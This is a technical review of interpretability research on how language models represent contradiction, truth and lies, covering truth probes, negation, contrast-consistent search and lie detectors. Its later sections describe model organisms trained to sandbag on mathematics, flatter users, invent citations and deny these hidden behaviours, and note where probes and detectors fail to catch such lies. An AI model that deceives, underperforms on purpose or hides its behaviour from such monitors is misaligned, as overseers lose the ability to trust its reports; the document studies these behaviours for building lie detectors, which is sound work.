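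The study also traced how the order of the evidence affects the activations and the answer. If one statement contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, so a pure contradiction signal should be about equally strong in either order. A contest between two candidate answers could easily favour the first or the last. The order effects fit a contest better, although a model could have both a contest and a contradiction signal.

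In experiments on ordinary sentences, people often create a contradiction by adding "not" to the first statement, so the word is again an obvious clue. A balanced test would pair "The dog is asleep" with "The dog is awake", which contradicts it without a negation, and with "The dog is not awake", which contains a negation but agrees with it.

Conflicts between names, such as Madrid and Seville, avoid this problem, but a probe may detect only that the text mentions two cities. A contradiction probe should respond to "Ana was born in Madrid" followed by "Ana was born in Seville", but not to "Ana lives in Madrid and works in Seville", which is consistent. Until researchers rule out both shortcuts, successful probes are weak evidence that a model represents incompatibility between statements.

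The evidence is also thin for contradictions within a model's memory, where conflicting training data lead it to answer differently when someone rewords a question. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) identifies only two notable earlier studies of this kind of conflict and uses interpretability tools to look for where a model stores the conflicting facts.

### A word that the model did not choose

Users of some language models can write the beginning of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. The prefilled text may contain a word that the model would not have produced. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used prefilling to test whether Anthropic's models compare their replies with their own earlier activations.

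Lindsey gave models a sentence and told them to reply with the word that came to mind, but prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models typically answered that it was an accident. They could have worked this out from the text alone, because "bread" is an unlikely response to a sentence about something else.

The next step was to change the activations and leave the text as it was. For a word $w$, Lindsey took the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about $w$" and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

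$$v_w = h(w) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{u} h(u).$$

When Lindsey added the vector for "bread" to the activations before the prefilled word, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own choice and made up a reason for it. Across 50 random pairs of sentences and words, the model called the word an accident less often when the matching concept was injected. Of the models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops.

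In one control, adding the vector after the prefilled word, during the question about it, did not have a similar effect. In another, Lindsey measured the reduction against a baseline that accounted for injections of unrelated concepts. The model's answer therefore depends on whether the word in the reply matches what was active beforehand. This is better evidence of a comparison than the studies of text and images provide, because making one answer more likely would be enough to produce most of their results.

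How the model makes the comparison is unknown. Lindsey suggests that it may use an attention head whose query $q$ represents the word in the reply and whose key $k$ represents the word the model was about to produce, so that $q \cdot k$ is large when the two match. To represent a mismatch, the model would also need something like the absence unit, which becomes active when this score is low. Lindsey has not located such a head.

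The injected vector also may not act as an intention. It comes from a prompt about bread, so it may just make the earlier sentence seem to be about bread. The model could then judge that "bread" was a natural reply without consulting any record of what it had planned to say. Lindsey separately measured whether the model could transcribe the sentence correctly, but this would show only that the model can still read the words, not that their apparent topic is unchanged.

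### The dispute over introspection

Most criticism concerns another experiment in the same paper. Lindsey told a model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. The production models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

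In the review *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December, Shiller (2026) repeated existing versions of this experiment on many different models and tested explanations that do not involve introspection. Shiller calls the current results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection, which generally weakens the case for it. The strongest candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can examine directly, so Shiller thinks researchers with access should have to show that these models are different.

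One such factor is a general tendency to answer "yes". *Introspection or entropy?* tests whether an injection also makes open models more likely to say "yes" to unrelated factual questions, and finds that these models do not meet its criteria for introspection. Lindsey ran a control for this tendency using 20 questions whose correct answer is "no". Another replication, *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b*, found no clear case of introspection in Llama 3.1 405B at any layer or strength it tested.

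However, a model that denies an injection may still have an internal signal of it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied in its output that a concept had been injected, while its residual stream showed signs of having detected the injection. These signs weakened in the final layers. The researchers could also recover up to 1.36 bits about which of nine concepts they had injected, out of a possible $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$. Unrelated questions showed smaller shifts.

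The replication on Llama also describes a study by Lederman and Mahowald (2026) in which large open models could detect an anomaly without identifying the injected concept. That would be weak evidence for introspection, but detecting that something is wrong, whatever it is, would be closer to a general mismatch signal than correctly naming the concept.

These objections only partly affect the prefilled-word experiment. If the injection caused a general push towards "yes", the effect should also appear when the injection comes after the word or concerns an unrelated concept. Lindsey's controls make this explanation unlikely. But the experiment used only one or a few prompts, and outsiders cannot repeat it because they cannot inject vectors into Claude.

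### Whether different conflicts share a signal

A general conflict signal would have to respond in the same way to a false passage, a blue strawberry and an unwanted word. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) trained probes to sort the activations of three models that reason about images into four classes. It compared a linear probe with a small neural network to see whether the classes correspond to simple directions. But a classifier trained to tell classes of conflict apart learns what distinguishes them and may ignore what they have in common. Training a probe on one type of conflict and testing it on another would test directly for a general signal.

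Conflicts between instructions provide some evidence against a shared direction. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) studied prompts with two conflicting instructions, which came either from the system prompt and the user or from people with different social roles. Linear probes could predict how the model would resolve the conflict, with an AUROC above 0.89 in every setting. The direction for conflicts between system and user was distinct from the directions for all three kinds of social conflict. However, because these probes read the model's decision, models could still detect all these conflicts in the same way and resolve them differently.

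Lindsey's two experiments also suggest separate mechanisms. Models reported injected thoughts best when the injection was about two thirds of the way through the network, but accepted prefilled words most readily when it was slightly past the middle. The layer that worked best for the first task was ineffective for the second. Lindsey's simplest explanation is that models have several circuits that each do one narrow job. These results, together with the competition between sources in text and images, make a single signal for every kind of conflict unlikely, although few experiments have tested for one directly.

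## Why negation is a test for truth probes

The statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" conflicts with what a model learned in training. The studies of knowledge conflict looked for a signal of such a conflict in models that had a question to answer. Other researchers look for it in models that are only reading a statement. They search for a truth direction, which is a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. Negation is a good test of such a direction because adding "not" reverses the truth of a statement but leaves nearly all its words in place.

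### How researchers find a truth direction

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simple statements about facts that the Llama-2 models had very likely learned, such as which country a city is in. To find where the models represent whether a statement is true, the researchers used a prompt that labels two statements TRUE or FALSE and leaves a third unlabelled. The third statement was "Chicago is in Canada" in one run and "Toronto is in Canada" in another, and they copied activations from one run to the other. The answer changed when they copied activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement, or at the final position, where the model produces its answer. Activations at the end of the statement, including its full stop, seem to summarise the whole sentence, so the researchers looked for the truth direction there.

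The simplest way to find it is to subtract the average activation of the false statements, $\mu^-$, from that of the true ones, $\mu^+$:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

After the data are centred, a statement with activation $x$ then gets the score $\theta \cdot x$, and a high score means "true". Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, classified statements about as well as the difference of averages but found directions with less influence on the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark used directions found on statements about cities to change LLaMA-2-13B's verdicts on statements about Spanish translations. On a scale where 1 means that the model calls a false statement true as confidently as it does a real true one, the difference of averages scored 0.77 and logistic regression scored 0.13.

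This is good causal evidence, but not necessarily about truth. A direction computed from likely and unlikely text that contained no facts scored 0.70 on the same test. For the Spanish statements, the probability the model assigns to a sentence has a correlation of 0.95 with its truth, so the test can hardly separate the two. Negated statements can separate them. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, and across the negated statements about cities the correlation between probability and truth is −0.63.

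*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer transformer to show one possible reason why a model trained to predict text might learn to distinguish true statements from false ones. If true statements tend to appear together, and so do false ones, then recognising which kind of text it has been given helps the model predict what comes next. The transformer first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false.

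### A probe that reads past "not"

Some of the first truth probes failed on negation. In 2023 the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested a probe trained by Azaria and Mitchell and found that it did not generalise to statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with a simple model of the activation:

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

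Here $\mu$ is an average activation, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is the general truth direction, and $t_P$ is usually called the polarity direction. The second name is slightly misleading, because the coefficient of $t_P$ is $\tau p$, which represents whether the statement would be true without any "not". It is 1 for both "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Madrid is not the capital of Spain", and −1 for both sentences if Seville replaces Madrid.

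Suppose that $t_G = (1, 0)$, $t_P = (0, 2)$ and $\mu = 0$. True affirmative statements then lie at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), so a probe trained only on affirmative statements points along $t_G + t_P = (1, 2)$. The table compares this probe's scores with those of a probe along $t_G$.

| Statement | True? | Activation | Score along $t_G + t_P$ | Score along $t_G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid is the capital of Spain | yes | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
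| Seville is the capital of Spain | no | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Seville is not the capital of Spain | yes | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Madrid is not the capital of Spain | no | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The first probe is perfect on affirmative statements and wrong on every negated one. In general, its score for a true negated statement is

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2,$$

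so it reverses negated statements whenever $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$. This is easiest to picture when the two directions are at right angles, but the cross terms cancel at any angle. If $t_P$ were only half as long as $t_G$, the same probe would classify all four statements correctly, with a smaller margin on the negated ones.

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements fixes this. The average of the two true activations is then (1, 0) and that of the two false ones is (−1, 0), so $t_P$ cancels. Adding the negated statements about cities improved Marks and Tegmark's probes, mainly on negated statements about Spanish words. A signal that shifts every negated statement by the same amount, like the negation signal in Gemma, would be a milder problem. It moves true and false statements together, so it could put the probe's threshold in the wrong place but could not reverse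 the order of their scores.

### Where in the network the reversal happens

The model predicts a complete reversal in some conditions, and *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a nearly complete one. An axis fitted to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, where chance is 0.5. A direction computed from both kinds scored 0.954 on the negated ones. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415. If those two directions are equally long, $t_P$ is about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$. However, Vicidomini chose the layer by its performance on affirmative statements, and the choice of layer matters a great deal.

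Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities ranked the negated versions almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

The lengths of the two directions changed accordingly. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 9 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33 per cent, and by layer 16 $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$. As expected, the reversal ended roughly where the two were equal. Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions separating true from false for affirmative and negated statements were opposite in early layers, then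 at right angles, and finally the same.

The early probes probably detect whether the city and the country belong together, a feature like the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark suggest. Poulis and colleagues conclude that these probes mainly capture polarity, but that can't be quite right, because all their training statements were affirmative and a probe that detected only polarity would be at chance on them. In the early layers, the model has linked Paris with France but has not yet applied the "not", so a probe there treats the sentence much like a bag of words. The timing also fits the work on "An animal that is not an amphibian", in which Llama's attention heads around layer 14 combined the negation with the excluded property.

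On this evidence, the two-dimensional representation that Bürger and colleagues describe is a stage in the computation rather than the final form in which models represent truth. Either way, the practical advice is to train probes on negated statements and test them at several layers.

### Learning from negation without labels

All these probes need somebody to label the statements, which is a problem if the aim is to find truths that a model represents but people don't know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed using negation instead of labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

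CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It takes the model's activations for both and subtracts the average of all the "Yes" texts from the first and the average of all the "No" texts from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

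$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

The consistency term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by outputting 0.5 every time, so the confidence term requires one of the two to be close to 0. With $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04. With 0.5 for both probabilities, the terms are 0 and 0.25, and with 0.9 for both, they are 0.64 and 0.81.

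CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. CCS still relies partly on labels, because its loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true", and Burns and colleagues counted whichever labelling was more accurate.

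CCS rules out the mistake that affirmative probes make, at least when the pairs consist of a statement and its negation. In the model of Bürger and colleagues, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" have the same $t_P$ component. A probe that read only $t_P$ would give both the same probability, so its loss would be high. But many other features have a low loss, which is a problem for CCS.

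### Why consistency does not single out knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the question can satisfy CCS perfectly. Let $h(q)$ be such a feature, for example 1 if question $q$ mentions an animal and 0 if it does not. Define a probe by

$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q).$$

The consistency term is then $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the confidence term is also 0. The probe outputs "yes" for every question about animals and "no" for every other question, and no probe can have a lower loss.

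A second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. Any such probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers by replacing $p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ on each question where its answer differs from the chosen one. This leaves the loss unchanged, provided that the confidence term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. The original term does not, but a corrected version does.

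The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They asked Chinchilla-70B whether film reviews were positive or negative and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance for every unsupervised method. Many CCS probes identified the random word with 100 per cent accuracy. Only a probe's random starting weights determined which feature it learned.

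Both texts in a pair end with the same random word, so a linear probe that detected only "Banana" would give them equal probabilities and fail the consistency term. To succeed, the probe needs a direction for the combination of the random word with the answer "positive" or "negative". The model must have represented that combination, which is surprising because it doesn't help with the task in the prompt.

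A more realistic version added a random opinion of each review from Alice, a character the prompt described as an expert. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion regardless of the review. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. In a third version, the prompt described only Alice's general views, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned to predict her answers on the topic of those views.

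CCS seems to find whatever differs most between the two texts of a pair, and its consistency rule may contribute little. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation that taking the strongest direction among the differences is 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS. This can go wrong with negation. When Vicidomini combined affirmative and negated sentences, the strongest direction among differences between true and false statements had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with $t_P$ and only 0.157 with $t_G$. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to improve CCS by removing prominent distractions before the search, but this cannot guarantee that what is left is knowledge.

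### From truth to belief

Levinstein and Herrmann had already argued that consistency under negation is too weak a condition to pick out a model's beliefs. "Most people believe this" and "this is easy to verify" would satisfy it about as well as "this is true". Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the statements they used can't distinguish between these properties, since simple, uncontroversial facts that are true are also widely believed and verifiable.

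Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. They argue that keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict words, so they reject the claim that a system trained to predict words could not have beliefs. They consider it an empirical question whether a given model tracks truth in this way, and the probes they tested did not answer it.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes part of their diagnosis. It attributes inconsistent results on negation to the models rather than to the probing method, because some models lack the consistent truth direction found in more capable ones. Both explanations can be true. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail even when the model represents negation well, and adding negated statements to the training data will not fix the probe if the model does not represent negation well.

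### Truth in 1500

A probe that handles negation correctly could still be tracking what is true according to the current text rather than what the model would maintain in other contexts. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested this by asking models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In this role, the models labelled as true 41 to 89 per cent of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without the role. The truth probes' readings also moved towards "true".

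When Ghosh removed the truth directions from the activations, the persona's effect shrank by only 0 to 13 per cent, which suggests that the persona changes the answer mostly without changing the model's internal verdict. If a persona had raised the share of accepted falsehoods from 5 to 65 per cent, cutting that effect by 13 per cent would still leave the share at about 57 per cent. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the persona's effect. Results were similar when models wrote full sentences.

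A probe can therefore predict an answer very well from a representation that plays no part in producing it. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The persona might act through a non-linear representation of truth, or through several copies of the verdict, so that removing one leaves the others.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Marks and Tegmark, who changed a model's verdicts by adding a truth direction. Adding a large vector shows that a direction can change the answer, whereas removing it tests whether the answer depends on it. Both results could hold in the same model if the truth direction is one of several inputs to the answer and the persona acts mainly through the others. It would help to measure how much the same removal affects ordinary answers. If it hardly affects those either, the result is more about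 how models produce answers in general than about personas.

A persona from 1500 might make a model more willing to accept any claim, which would look like adopting the beliefs of that time. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) therefore compares false claims that the persona's contemporaries believed with claims that are also false today but that they did not believe. Only a change in how the model treats the first kind relative to the second suggests that it is following the persona's beliefs.

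Probes follow a persona, as one would expect if truth directions arise the way Ravfogel and colleagues suggest. A signal that helps predict which statements come next should depend on who is speaking. Farquhar and colleagues similarly predicted that unsupervised methods might find a simulated character's knowledge instead of the model's own. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models also encode traits such as assertiveness differently under different personas, so probes made for the default assistant may work less well under others.

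A lie detector should not flag a model that is playing a scholar from the year 1500, because the model isn't lying, and a probe that follows the persona doesn't flag it. But such a probe might also fail to flag a model that adopted a deceptive role of its own accord.

### A sentence that no probe can classify

Jansma argues that a universal truth probe is impossible in principle. Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, adapts a result by the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a complete definition of its own truth. Let $t(s)$ be a probe's verdict on sentence $s$, and consider:

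"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

The probe is wrong in both cases, because it outputs FALSE if the sentence is true and TRUE if the sentence is false. The argument applies to any language that can describe the probe and its output, including English.

As an illustration, Jansma used a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 sentences. It classified 94 per cent of 36 new sentences correctly and could handle harmless self-reference, such as "This sentence is written in English", but its scores for the paradoxical sentences showed no clear pattern.

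Degrees of truth solve part of the problem. If a sentence can have any truth score from 0 to 1, then "This sentence is not true" must have a score $x$ with $x = 1 - x$, which gives 0.5. But "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" has no consistent score. If its score is below 0.5, it is true and should score 1, and if its score is 0.5 or above, it is false and should score 0.

The argument is sound, but it has little to do with directions or neural networks. It applies equally to a non-linear probe, and to a person judging a sentence about their own verdict. It rules out a probe that is right about every sentence, but a useful probe only needs to be right about a restricted set. Marks and Tegmark restricted theirs from the start to simple, unambiguous factual statements. A monitor that checks whether a model is truthful about a city or a bank balance doesn't need to judge sentences about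 the monitor's own output. It may fail to detect some of these, since a sentence can refer to the monitor indirectly, but such cases are rare and easy to treat with suspicion. Experiments are needed to find out how large the restricted set can be.

### How far truth directions reach

Conjunction is fairly easy for probes. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on single statements about cities also worked on sentences that joined two of them with "and", such as one that places Paris in France and Dortmund in Germany, as long as the probes used a suitable layer.

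Probes do much worse on counting, with statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". Probes trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of about 0.6 on lists of five, and even probes trained on the longer lists reached only about 0.75. The decline began with lists of three. A model can judge "exactly 2" of two cities by checking that both are in the country, which is a conjunction, but with three cities it has to count. Arithmetic showed the same pattern, and probes trained on two operations scored about 0.65 on three.

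These failures do not necessarily show that the truth direction stops tracking truth. If a model of this size can't work out whether the count is right while reading the sentence, its activations contain no answer for a probe to find. Comparing the probe's results with the models' own performance would show which failures come from the probe, but Poulis and colleagues leave that to future work.

The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the direction had little similarity to the one without the question. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, so the change apparently depended on whether the model was judging the statement or just reading it. With the question in place, probes trained on arithmetic worked almost perfectly on simple facts, including negated ones.

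Longer contexts also change truth directions. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma) compared truth directions with and without added context in four models. The two directions were roughly at right angles in early layers and closer together in middle layers, and context generally widened the gap between true and false statements. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that probes transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones.

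*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a failure similar to the one with negation. Its probes worked across five types of truth and on most existing honesty tests, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 when models lied to agree with a user. They did equally badly when the user expected false claims, so that a true answer counted as the lie. A probe trained on all the cases did well. As with negated statements, there was a direction that fitted every case, but training on narrower data did not find it.

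Larger models seem to have more general truth directions. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y". Negation causes a similar reversal, but neither of these forms contains the word "not". In the 70-billion-parameter version, both separated in the same direction. The trend may continue in much larger models. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that lie detectors improved with capability across 31 models of up to a trillion parameters when a prompt led the models to lie. However, the detectors that read activations did much worse on models trained to say the opposite of what they believed.

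## From an internal mismatch to a lie detector

A truth probe estimates whether a model represents a statement as true. A lie detector has to establish more, because a model can say something false without lying. Whether a probe for truth or conflict can detect lies therefore depends on what the model believes when it speaks.

### What counts as a lie

A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute use nearly the same definition. Their definition is broader than everyday usage because it does not require an intention to deceive. It is stricter than the definition in some earlier research because the model must believe the statement is false in the same context in which it makes it.

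Suppose a model says that Seville is the capital of Spain. It may have made an error because it learned the wrong answer in training, or it may be repeating a falsehood that somebody trained into it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. Such a model may have learned only a reflex that involves no belief about the right answer, or it may have learned that the name Alice changes which answer is right.

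Role play is harder to classify. One honesty test casts the model as a secret-service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the agent's posture and gaze between lines of dialogue, which suggests that it was writing fiction, in which case a lie told by the agent would not be a lie to the user.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. After the prompts from the honesty test, by contrast, it almost always gave its real identity once told to stop role-playing. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake.

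### Two designs for a detector

Let $b$ be 1 if the model believes a claim and −1 if it believes the claim is false. Let $a$ be 1 if the model asserts the claim and −1 if it denies it. The model is lying when

$$a\,b = -1.$$

A detector can make this comparison outside the model by reading the belief from the activations, taking the assertion from the text and checking whether they agree. A truth probe offers a shortcut by detecting whether the model represents its own sentence as false. The observer then only has to know that the sentence was an assertion and not, say, a line in a story.

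The other design reads the mismatch directly, usually with a probe trained on examples of lying and honesty. As with conflicts between memory and a passage, a linear probe cannot compute the product $ab$ from separate directions for $a$ and $b$. This design therefore works only if the model represents the mismatch itself or something that accompanies it, such as a plan to mislead, but it can be used without knowing what the lie is about.

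An outside comparison can miss deception that involves no false statement. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) wrote a truthful, a false and a misleading answer to each of 97 questions. The misleading answer about what a hippopotamus eats was that most African predators hunt prey such as antelope and zebras. A truth probe for Llama-3.1-8B flagged 83.5 per cent of the false answers, 53.6 per cent of the misleading ones and 22.7 per cent of the truthful ones.

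Training the probe on answers that followed a question raised the figure for misleading answers to 74.2 per cent and lowered the figure for truthful answers to 7.2 per cent. The improved probe may partly detect that an answer does not fit its question, since a sentence about predators contains no information about the hippopotamus. Berger also fed the answers to the models as text, so the experiment measured how probes classify sentences, not whether they catch a lying model.

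For either design to work as a lie detector, five things have to be true:

- The model has a belief on the matter.
- It still encodes that belief while it asserts the opposite.
- A detector can read the belief or the conflict.
- The reading carries over to lies unlike the training examples.
- The reading tracks lying and not the topic, the tone or words such as "not".

### Whether the model has a belief

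Models usually have beliefs about familiar facts such as the capital of Spain, but the lies that worry safety researchers are about less familiar matters, such as whether a model has a hidden goal. To study these lies, researchers train models, called model organisms, to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. But a model can learn to deny something without believing the denial is false.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One family had been trained to underperform on tests, and its developers wrote that the models probably did not think of themselves as underperforming.

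Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about its own behaviour are unreliable even before it is trained to hide something. When asked about four hidden behaviours it did not have, it reported having them in 17.5 to 20 per cent of its answers, compared with 0 to 2.5 per cent for two Qwen models. A false denial from such an unreliable model may therefore be an error rather than a lie.

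Labels can be wrong even for factual questions. One existing test pressures models not to help with dangerous requests and counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model had answered correctly before. When the Institute's researchers used another model to check the answer key, its results conflicted with the key for 34 per cent of the supposed lies and 13 per cent of the honest answers. Some of the "lies" may therefore have been correct answers. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) labelled about 200,000 examples, and roughly a quarter of the labels changed when a stronger model reviewed them.

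Because of these problems, when a detector fails on such data, researchers can't tell whether it missed a lie or there was none. They could settle this by first verifying what the model believes, but finding out what a model believes when it says the opposite is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method has exposed.

Cooney and colleagues accepted this restriction in their study of June 2026 and used the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, to verify beliefs. They made 13 model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with seven hidden behaviours between them. Four behaviours came from an existing collection:

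- avoiding or reframing requests that could increase animal suffering;
- giving uncritical praise to users who seem to work at Anthropic;
- inventing citations about AI safety;
- presenting itself as better than other models.

Of the last three organisms, one believed that the user was female, one believed that the user was male, and one deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English. There are 13 models rather than 14 because one of the behaviours did not produce consistent lies in Qwen 3.5.

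To make each one, the researchers wrote instructions that described the behaviour and how to deny it. They ran the base model with these instructions on about 2,000 questions, mixed with ordinary trivia. Another model lightly corrected the replies. The researchers then trained the base model on the corrected replies without the instructions, so it learned to behave as if it still had them.

When a user asks one of the finished models whether it believes the user is male or female, the model writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this. It then tells the user that it has no information about their gender. To verify the beliefs, the researchers removed any reply whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them.

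### Whether the belief survives the lie

The reasoning is good evidence that the model holds the belief during the conversation where it lies. But the researchers trained the model on such reasoning, so "the user is female" could be a learned phrase with little connection to the model's other computations.

They therefore tested whether the belief affected new tasks that did not ask about it. One task was to translate an English sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The female model used the feminine "allée". Across such tasks, the gender models acted on the intended belief in 60 per cent of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78 per cent for Qwen 3.6. An earlier organism that was supposed to believe the user was female still assumed a male user 23 per cent of the time. The mathematics models did better, planning to underperform on 94 per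 cent of new questions on average.

Even a model that fully held the belief would not reach 100 per cent on the gender tasks, because many can be answered well without considering gender. The results make a pure reflex unlikely. They show less about what the model encodes when it denies the belief, because translating a sentence does not involve lying.

A model's beliefs can change with the role it plays. Ghosh found that truth-probe readings shift when a model adopts a persona, so a belief the model states in one conversation may be absent in another. Hopkins and colleagues raise this possibility for their own data. A model playing a press officer might not be lying about a product recall if it holds different beliefs in that role.

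### Whether a detector can read the belief or the conflict

A model's lies may not have a common internal form. Smith and colleagues use the analogy of a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack. The program may have no internal feature for that attack, because it chooses each move through a new search. Similarly, a model's lies could form a clear pattern in its behaviour without a shared mechanism. The earlier evidence is encouraging, since many simple statements do share a truth direction, but there is little evidence for a general conflict signal.

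The Institute's study tested four detectors, only one of which makes an outside comparison. A chain-of-thought judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the model's reasoning and answer, but not the model's instructions to lie. The judge rated its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a detection.

The Apollo probe, which follows an earlier published method, reads the model's activations directly. It is trained on ready-made statements of fact, each paired with an instruction to be honest or deceptive and cut off five words before its end. The probe learns to distinguish the honest condition from the deceptive one using the activations at the last five tokens of these shortened statements. It judges a new reply by averaging its scores over all the words of the visible answer.

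A third method used the model's answers to 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the possible lie. For each question, it recorded how much more probable "yes" was than "no", and a classifier looked for patterns in the 50 numbers that distinguished lying models from honest ones. The method needs the model's answer probabilities but not its activations.

The new method, the Did-You-Lie probe, reads a model's activations after a follow-up question. The researchers first asked a model which countries famous cities are in, and instructed it to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then insist that it had told the truth. They kept only questions that the model could answer correctly without pressure. They then asked "did you lie in the last message?" and recorded the activations at the model's "yes" or "no". They trained the probe to predict from these activations whether the original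 answer was a lie, regardless of the model's reply.

The researchers discarded honest answers followed by a false confession, so every "yes" in the training data came after a lie. A probe could therefore learn to detect only the word "yes". It would then catch every model that confessed to a lie but none that kept lying.

For the main test, the researchers used about 5,000 replies to trivia questions, with 64 different prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. They again required the model to know the answer when asked neutrally. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to maintain its lie if challenged. They measured balanced accuracy,

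$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of lies flagged} + \text{share of honest replies passed}),$$

which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses or flags nothing.

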